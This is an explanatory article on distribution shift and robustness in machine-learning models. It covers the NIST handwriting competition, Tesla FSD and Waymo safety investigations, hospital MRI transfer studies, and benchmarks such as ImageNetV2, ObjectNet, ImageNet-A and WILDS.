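# Distribution shift and robustness in deployed vision and language models

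## What is distribution shift, and why can a model that passes its tests fail in use?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on daytime video may have to work at night, or a translation system trained on news articles may receive social media comments. Accuracy can then fall even though nobody has altered or attacked the model, and the output often shows no sign of the drop. Before release, developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so a good score provides little evidence of how well the model will perform on other data.

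### Training and the random split

Most image and text models learn from examples, many of which pair an input, such as a photograph, with a right answer, such as "dog". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters, one small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the average loss. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes two averages. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples, which a developer can compute. The risk is the expected loss over the whole population from which those examples came. In practice nobody can compute the risk, so developers train the model to lower the empirical risk and hope that the risk falls too.

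A model could reach a low empirical risk by memorising its examples, so developers shuffle the data, train on perhaps 80% of it and measure accuracy on the rest. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) state in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that if all samples are independent draws from one distribution, the loss on the held-out part is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new samples from that same distribution. Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that an error rate of 1% measured on 10,000 test images has a margin of only 0.2 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not for a change in where the data come from. Shuffling makes the training and test data similar to each other without making either more like the data the model will meet in use, such as images of next winter's roads.

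A random split can overstate a model's accuracy even on data from its training domain, because near-duplicates of training examples may land in the test set. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for building harder splits, includes a toy example with points forming two interlocking crescents. One classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to make the test points unlike the training points. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) gives a more telling comparison because it also tests on new text from the same domain, not just on deliberately hard splits. On one sentence-level task, BERT, an early language model, removed 80% of a random baseline's error under a random split but only 45% on the new samples.

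When the same-distribution condition fails, there is no general guarantee of how well a model will perform. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which everyone suddenly starts calling cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs don't change, so nothing in the inputs could reveal the shift, but a classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 5%. Any guarantee about performance under shift therefore depends on an assumption about what stays the same.

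### The NIST handwriting competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into the problem in 1992, when it organised a competition in reading handwritten characters with the Census Bureau. Entrants received over 300,000 character images to train on, written by 2,100 Census field workers, but the test characters came from 500 high-school students who had filled in the forms during class (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*). According to *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, many competitors had error rates under 1% on validation data held back from the training set but did much worse on the official test.

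NIST then measured the gap using a single fixed method. A classifier trained on digits from 450 Census workers misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits and 6.8% of the students'. One trained on digits from 450 students misread 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the Census workers'. Roughly 2 of the 5 percentage points between 1.7% and 6.8% arise because students' digits are harder to classify, even after training on students' digits. The other 3 or so come from the mismatch between the training and test groups.

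One cause was that students crossed their sevens, in the European way, far more often than Census workers did. Kodak cut its system's error from 4.7% to 4.1% by adding crossed sevens to the training data. NIST had also used different software to cut the characters out of each group's forms. The program for the Census forms failed on more characters, and may have discarded the most difficult ones as a result. Both the writers and the processing had changed, and the test score alone could not separate their effects. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended that buyers test any system on data from their own application.

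LeCun and colleagues instead put both groups of writers into both the training and the test set, with no individual writer in both. They called the result MNIST (for "modified NIST"), and it became one of the most widely used benchmarks in machine learning. By removing the shift, the new split restored the condition under which a test score predicts performance.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

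Let X stand for an input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting the two together, and it factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Distribution shift means that P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y, differs between training and use. This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is which answer is right for a given input. P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(X|Y) is what the inputs for that answer look like. *Shift Happens* (2021) credits the standard classification to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who sorted shifts by which factor changes and put the rest in a residual category.

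In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables, or covariates, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. For text, the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on news articles and then used on informal social media comments.

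In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. For example, the share of spam reaching a filter might double in a week while spam and ordinary mail each read as before. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled 10,000 valid US ZIP codes from NIST digits. The most common digits were 0, 3, 4 and 5, whereas 1, 2, 7 and 9 are the most common in MNIST's test set. Label shift does not always make a task harder. One classifier misread 2.07% of single MNIST digits, which would imply errors in 9.9% of five-digit codes if errors were independent, yet it got only 7.0% of the ZIP codes wrong. Wagstaff thinks the different mix of digits probably contributed. Each code also has a single writer, so errors may cluster in the same codes, which would lower the figure too.

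In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. Americans use different words for soft drinks in different regions, so the correct translation of a sentence can depend on where the reader lives. A hospital might also revise its criterion for calling a scan abnormal, and the same scan would then get a different label.

Covariate shift can harm a model's performance even though the right answers stay the same, and *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) examines why. A model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly for every possible input would still work when the inputs change. But training yields only an approximation, and a low average loss requires accuracy mainly where examples are plentiful. A detector trained almost entirely on daytime scenes can be badly wrong about night scenes and still have a low average loss.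 It may also depend on a spurious feature, such as a background that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

Distinguishing the kinds of shift is useful because they permit different repairs. Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the training examples by the ratio of P(X) in use to P(X) in training, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. This fails for inputs that could not have occurred in training, because their weight would be infinite. Under label shift, a developer can use Bayes' theorem to correct the model's probabilities for the new class frequencies. For example, if half the training patients were ill and the model gives a scan a 50% probability of disease, the corrected probability is 10% in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. Concept shift is harder to repair, and when it is severe, developers may have few options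 besides collecting new labels.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate and label shift when each input has only one possible right answer, as with a legible digit. Papers also use different terms for the arrival of new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts it as label shift, while *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, calls it semantic shift and defines it as training and test data having no labels in common.

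### Day and night

A model's score can move even when every kind of input in use was already present in training. Take a detector that is right 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. On a test set with 90% daytime images it scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

and on a set with equal shares of day and night it scores

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The model is the same in both lines. Each ten-point fall in the share of daytime images lowers its accuracy by 2.5 points, down to 70% on a vehicle that runs only at night. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania call this subpopulation shift, in which the same groups appear in different proportions. In a domain shift, the source or setting of the data changes, for example from photographs to clip art. The day and night case is also a covariate shift, since P(X) changes while the right answer for any given frame stays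 the same.

A second detector that was right 92.5% of the time in both conditions would get the same score on the first test set, and only results broken down by lighting would show the difference. This is why some metrics report a model's performance on its worst group. MNIST's published error rates also average over groups with different error rates. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to their writers and found that students wrote half of the public test set and Census workers the other half, and that the clean Census digits add little to the total error. The error rate on students' writing must therefore be close to twice the published figure. Error rates also varied by region in Wagstaff's ZIP code example, where the classifier with a 7.0% error rate overall had a rate of about 1% in one Massachusetts sector and 13% in Puerto Rico.

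### Four sources of shift

The formal kinds of shift describe which factor changes, but not why. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* distinguishes this "mechanistic" classification from a "causal" one, and notes that common real-world causes may not fit clearly into the mathematical categories. Four sources of shift are especially important for vision and language models: photometric change, occlusion, compositional novelty and temporal drift.

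A photometric change alters the recorded pixel values of a scene, such as its brightness, contrast, colour or noise, but not its contents or layout. It is the standard case of covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays constant. When the change is extreme, though, P(Y|X) may not stay constant. If a frame is almost black, a pedestrian and an empty road produce the same pixels, so the best answer depends on how often people walk there.

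An object is occluded when something in front of it or the edge of the frame hides part of it. Occlusion also changes P(X) and reaches the same limit. A shoe visible under a parked van still indicates a pedestrian, but once the van hides the shoe as well, the single image no longer shows whether anyone is there.

Compositional novelty, a new combination of familiar elements, fits the three definitions less well. Suppose the training images show red cubes and blue spheres, and the model then receives an image of a blue cube. Each colour and shape may be exactly as common as before, with only the pairing new. This is formally covariate shift, but the pairing had zero probability in training, so there are no examples of it to reweight. If the model must name the pairing ("blue cube"), the label is also new, and none of the three definitions covers that.

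Temporal drift is shift caused by time passing between training and use, and it can take any of the three forms or several at once. For example, new car designs change the inputs, an epidemic changes how common a diagnosis is, and an election can change the right answer to "Who is the president?" even though the question stays the same.

### How shift differs from an attack

In an adversarial attack, someone searches for an input that makes a particular model fail, often by changing an ordinary input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A shift such as nightfall darkens every frame, regardless of the detector's weak points. The two problems therefore need different measurements. Performance under shift is naturally measured by average accuracy over the new conditions, or over the worst-served group within them. For an attack, we need to know whether the attacker can reach any input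 that makes the model fail, and a model with excellent accuracy at night may still have many such inputs.

Some cases fall in between. Spammers reword their messages once a filter catches the old ones. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has linked Oxford shoes to repayment. Applicants learn of this and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. In both cases people are reacting to the model, but they need not be searching for individual inputs that fool it. The "adversarial splits" in the literature on test sets are tests that researchers make harder on purpose, with no attacker involved.

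### The models

Unlike the classifiers described so far, CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, does not need a fixed list of labels. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for text. Training on images and captions from the web brings the two lists close together for a matching pair and pushes them apart for a mismatched one. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate label ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the image's. This flexibility makes it hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for CLIP, since that depends on what its enormous collection of web training images contained.

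A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together, and the term now usually means one that answers in text, as multimodal chatbots do. In a common design, an image network, sometimes the one from CLIP, converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes these along with the question. The input X is then a picture plus a question, and either can shift. For example, a VLM that answers common questions about ordinary street scenes may fail when either the question or the scene is unusual.

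Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of mostly web text. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to follow instructions. Thomas and colleagues note that much of the training text is already years old when training begins. Users ask their questions later still, so some temporal drift is normal in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states that training on many data sources often improves performance in new settings, but deployment conditions still don't exactly match the mixture in the training data.

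## What has gone wrong when deployed systems met unfamiliar conditions?

Some of the most detailed public records of AI failures in difficult conditions concern cars. US carmakers have to report safety defects, and certain crashes involving automated driving, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes many of the documents. These usually show what a vehicle did and in what conditions, but they contain little about training data, so readers mostly have to infer whether distribution shift was the cause.

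### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives the car using only cameras to observe the road, while a human driver supervises and takes over when necessary. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

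At first the agency asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to such conditions. It has since narrowed the question to FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla developed this system when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. If FSD misses a car ahead in fog, an attentive driver can still brake, but a driver who has come to rely on FSD may need a warning early enough to act.

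In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have the system. The earlier estimate of 2.4 million covered two fewer model years, so the increase doesn't mean the problem has spread.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three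 of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

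NHTSA's open inquiry does not establish a defect in Tesla's system. The agency wrote in March that the available data "raise concerns", and it still used the term "Alleged Defect" in its July letter to Tesla. Some press coverage has gone further, including Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which reported that the agency had found that the system fails to warn drivers. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek says such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean completion by September 2027. In August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its 24 numbered requests, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December the agency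 had not announced a recall or said that it had closed the investigation.

NHTSA's documents do not establish that FSD was trained on too few examples of fog and glare. In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train, validate and test two versions of its "failsafe" software. An answer would show how unfamiliar those conditions were to that software. The agency also asked about several other possible explanations in the same letter.

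One possible explanation is that the cameras did not record enough information. Dense fog can completely hide a vehicle from a camera. More training on fog would not help in that case, though another sensor might detect the vehicle. NHTSA asked at what distance Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

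Tesla may also have faced a trade-off between missed warnings and false ones. Suppose that visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that a detector notices 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. Over 1,000 minutes, it would average about 20 false alarms and fewer than one correct alarm. A developer could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more. If they had, the misses would stem partly from the choice of threshold, even if the training data included plenty of fog.

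A system may correctly detect a problem without the driver realising it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked why. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggested to the agency that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening, so it also asked about Tesla's publicity, including a post on X stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

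### Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones

Waymo's robotaxis can operate without a human driver, so the software has to both detect hazards and decide how to respond. Waymo recalled its driving system twice in the spring and early summer of 2026. It owns all the affected cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, and in both it left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

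Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an unoccupied robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at a lower speed. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water.

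The car detected the hazard and then took the wrong action, so the fault lay at least partly in the decision. Perception may still have contributed. Slowing down for a puddle is sensible, and Waymo did not disclose how deep the software estimated the water to be. If the software mistook deep water for shallow, an unfamiliar kind of flood could have led to the bad decision. If it estimated the depth correctly, the fault is more likely in the rule for what to do next.

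Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Later that month Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributed to extreme weather and to robotaxis driving into flooded areas.

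The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events:

- In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, there were six events in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

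Waymo says the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the cars failed to identify the closed lane, or identified it and entered anyway to avoid something else. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentioned only the failure to recognise closures, which makes the case look more like a pure perception problem than Waymo's account does.

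Even in Phoenix, failing to recognise a sign doesn't prove that the sign was unlike those in the training data. Something could have hidden it, or the software could have made an ordinary error on a familiar sign. Waymo would have to compare the scenes with its training data to find out, and the report contains no such comparison.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed more remote assistance. The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety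 Recalls On The Same Day*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and issued two further recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

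An earlier Waymo recall shows that a car can fail in a familiar situation. In December 2025 the company reported that some cars had stopped for a school bus, or begun to stop, but then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Calling this a failure under distribution shift would require evidence that the buses or their surroundings were unusual.

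### Medical models on other hospitals' scans

Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients, so moving a diagnostic model to another hospital can expose it to a new domain. The evidence here comes from planned tests, not accident reports. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that classify how aggressive a prostate cancer is. The study used ProstateNet, a collection of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on scans from one manufacturer or imaging protocol and tested it on scans from another, its AUC fell by 0.05 on average.

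AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. Here it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen aggressive cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen less aggressive one:

AUC = P(score of an aggressive case > score of a less aggressive case)

An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model whose AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, for example, would put 25 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order instead of 20.

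AUC does not depend on how common aggressive cancers are, because each pair contains one case of each kind, so label shift alone cannot explain the loss. Unless the loss was due to chance, the appearance of the scans within the groups must have changed. The scanners are a plausible cause. Borra and colleagues note that differences in hardware, the pulse sequence that produces the image, and the receiving coils can all alter MRI data. Models for CT scans are similarly sensitive to radiation dose, image reconstruction method and the timing of the contrast agent.

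But centres with different scanners may also have different patients. One hospital might receive more advanced cancers, which could be easier to tell apart on any machine. Scanning the same patients on two machines would separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients.

The average also doesn't show how many models lost accuracy, or whether a few lost far more than 0.05, and a hospital would need to know both. AUC can stay the same while a model becomes much less useful. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change, but a hospital that kept the old cut-off for calling a cancer aggressive would miss more aggressive cancers. It could correct this by choosing a new cut-off from local cases, without retraining the model.

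### Attributing a failure to shift

An investigator can't attribute a failure to shift without knowing how the same system performs in familiar conditions and how well it could perform in the new ones after suitable training. NIST had both results for handwritten digits, so it could separate the difficulty of the students' writing from the mismatch with the training data. For FSD, the equivalent test would compare the existing software with a version trained on plenty of fog, on the same foggy roads. Any improvement would be evidence of a training gap. Any remaining shortfall from clear-weather performance would reflect how hard fog is to see through, along with any weaknesses in the retrained software.

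Crash reports can't show how much more often a system crashes in unfamiliar conditions, because they leave out the trips that ended safely. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for a breakdown by visibility, so even complete totals would not let the agency calculate how much more often FSD crashes in fog than in clear weather. Overall crash rates don't show this either. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if they handle floods and closed lanes badly, since those make up little of their driving.

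Incident counts can also be misleading. Seven Waymo cars running the same generation of the driving system entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. If they all met the same closure, they probably repeated one error seven times, and the count would be weak evidence of how the system handles other closures.

In June, Waymo changed its cars' recognition, priorities and speed, along with its own procedures, so even if the incidents had stopped completely, it would have been unclear which change had worked. It is also unclear why the incidents returned. New closures may have looked different from those Waymo used to develop the repair, or the June software may still have ranked hazards badly.

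Operating limits can reduce the danger before anyone has found the cause. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether its problem is recognising cones or deciding how to respond to them. But the company has to know where the hazard will occur, which is easier for a planned closure than for a flash flood or a police roadblock. It also has to find the cause before it can safely lift the limit. More training images of cones might help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane, but would do little for one that recognises the closure and drives through it to avoid another hazard.

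## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Researchers usually measure robustness by running a model on two labelled test sets, one that resembles the training data and one that is shifted. They can combine the two accuracies in several ways, and the choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Drops, effective robustness and worst groups

The absolute drop is the ordinary accuracy minus the shifted accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the ordinary accuracy. If model A falls from 60% to 48% and model B from 80% to 68%, both have an absolute drop of 12 points. The relative drop is 20% for A and 15% for B, so B looks more robust by that measure. But A looks more robust by the relative increase in error rate, which is 30% for A (from 40% to 52%) and 60% for B (from 20% to 32%).

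None of these figures shows whether 12 points is a large loss for a model of that accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that does, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted set expected of a typical model that scores x on the ordinary set. Researchers estimate β by fitting a curve to the results of many reference models that had no special robustness training.

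For ImageNetV2, a replacement test set for photograph classifiers, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted the line β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, with accuracies in per cent. If models A and B had been tested on it, the results would be:

A: β(60) = 46.4, so ρ = 48 − 46.4 = +1.6

B: β(80) = 68.6, so ρ = 68 − 68.6 = −0.6

More accurate models tend to lose slightly less accuracy on ImageNetV2, so a 12-point drop is a little better than expected for a model that scores 60% on the original ImageNet test set and a little worse than expected for one that scores 80%. Model B is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images, because it gets 68% of them right.

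A method can have a high ρ and still lower accuracy on shifted data. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on its worst frame from a short run of similar video frames. Networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But among networks with the common ResNet-50 design, the robustness methods lowered accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted data. They call this change "relative robustness", which is easy to confuse with the relative drop.

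Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever group of test examples it handles worst. This measure would reveal a detector that does badly at night, but someone has to define the groups first, and small groups give noisy figures. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the test has 100 images per group, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 74% by chance alone.

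### Alternative test sets for ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Tests of natural shift use newly collected images instead of artificially altered ones, and many of the best known are alternative test sets for ImageNet classifiers.

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected Flickr images uploaded during a similar period and paid online workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones using the original instructions. Models' accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the resulting 10,000 photographs than on the original test set.

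Each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the drop had come from years of research tuning the models to the old test images, the newest models should have gained little on the new images, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, so a difference in how people clean a dataset can produce a double-digit drop.

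*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later estimate that the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is only 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built. Taori and colleagues report that people do about equally well on both datasets, so whatever makes the new photographs harder seems to affect mainly models.

*ObjectNet* deliberately changes the photographs much more. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and camera viewpoints. The random choices break the usual link between an object and its setting, so a classifier can't rely on chairs standing upright at tables. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. It has no training set, and its terms of use forbid using the images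 to adjust a model.

Some of the performance drop on ObjectNet may come from having to find the object in a busy scene. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) gave models only the object instead of the whole photograph, and their performance improved by about 20–30%, though a large drop remained. Borji also found that many of the images are hard even for people.

Two other sets change the style of the picture. ImageNet's annotators had been asked to exclude paintings and drawings, so Hendrycks and colleagues collected those for ImageNet-R ("renditions"). It has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Online workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.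 They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, and removed wrong results by hand. They wanted 50 black-and-white images per class. Where too few remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the 50,000 images are not all independent.

ImageNet-A is different because its creators selected images for difficulty. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted an image if either network classified it correctly from any of ten crops or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often each type of mistake could appear, then chose clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 were included in the final set of 7,500 images. People classify about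 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

The accuracies first reported for these sets were:

| Test set | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | PNASNet, the best tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ObjectNet | Six networks from 2012 to 2018 | Varies | 40–45 points lower |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121 | Over 90% | About 2% |

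The rows use different networks and sometimes different classes, so they don't rank the shifts by difficulty. A fairer comparison is possible for AlexNet, a network from 2012, which lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2 and 44.5 on the sketches. (Its ordinary accuracy comes from Recht and colleagues, not from the sketch study.)

The 2% score on ImageNet-A reflects how the images were filtered more than how rare such photographs are. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Scores also rose sharply on Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning in text whose makers had filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%, but BERT scored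 86% two months later.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 90% accuracy for EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on the original test images for 625 of the classes. Extending the line of Recht and colleagues gives a rough projection of about 80% on ImageNetV2 for such a model. The projection is rough because none of the models used to fit the line exceeded 83% accuracy.

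The line is even less reliable for models trained on web images, which may include many cartoons and sketches. CLIP has high effective robustness on several of these sets, but this could be partly because they are less of a shift for CLIP. In their ImageNet-R study, Hendrycks and colleagues raised the same problem about a network trained on a billion Instagram images.

### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered datasets whose shifts come from practical applications. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe three of them:

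- FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images to classify. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.
- iWildCam-WILDS contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test images come from cameras absent from the training data, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
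- Camelyon17-WILDS contains small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the model has to say whether a patch contains tumour. The shifted patches come from a hospital absent from the training data, where the staining and imaging differ.

The satellite test combines a change in time with a focus on one region, so its score alone doesn't isolate the accuracy lost over time. WILDS has no single figure for the drop in performance under shift, because its datasets pose different tasks. On Camelyon17, the drop varies greatly among models that are equally accurate without the shift.

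### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy reasonably well. To check this, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. They fitted a straight line to the 78 models that had only standard training.

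The fit was very close. The share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, r², was 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.83 for a set of YouTube video frames whose categories match ImageNet's less well. A high r² can still hide differences that matter to a user, because when models differ by 25 points or more, one that is 2 points above the line barely affects the fit.

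Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on or near the line for these datasets. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the three such models that Taori and colleagues highlight were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while a network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Training on only part of ImageNet lowered both accuracies but kept models on the same line.

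Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions like those in ImageNet-C was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion that methods for improving robustness to artificial corruptions don't help with natural shift. Training ResNet-50 on heavily distorted copies of its training images cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary images hardly changed (7.9% to 8.0%). But in their test on shopfronts, the error rate roughly doubled from North America to France whichever method they used. Training on distorted images seems to help much more with changes in texture and style than with differences in the buildings themselves.

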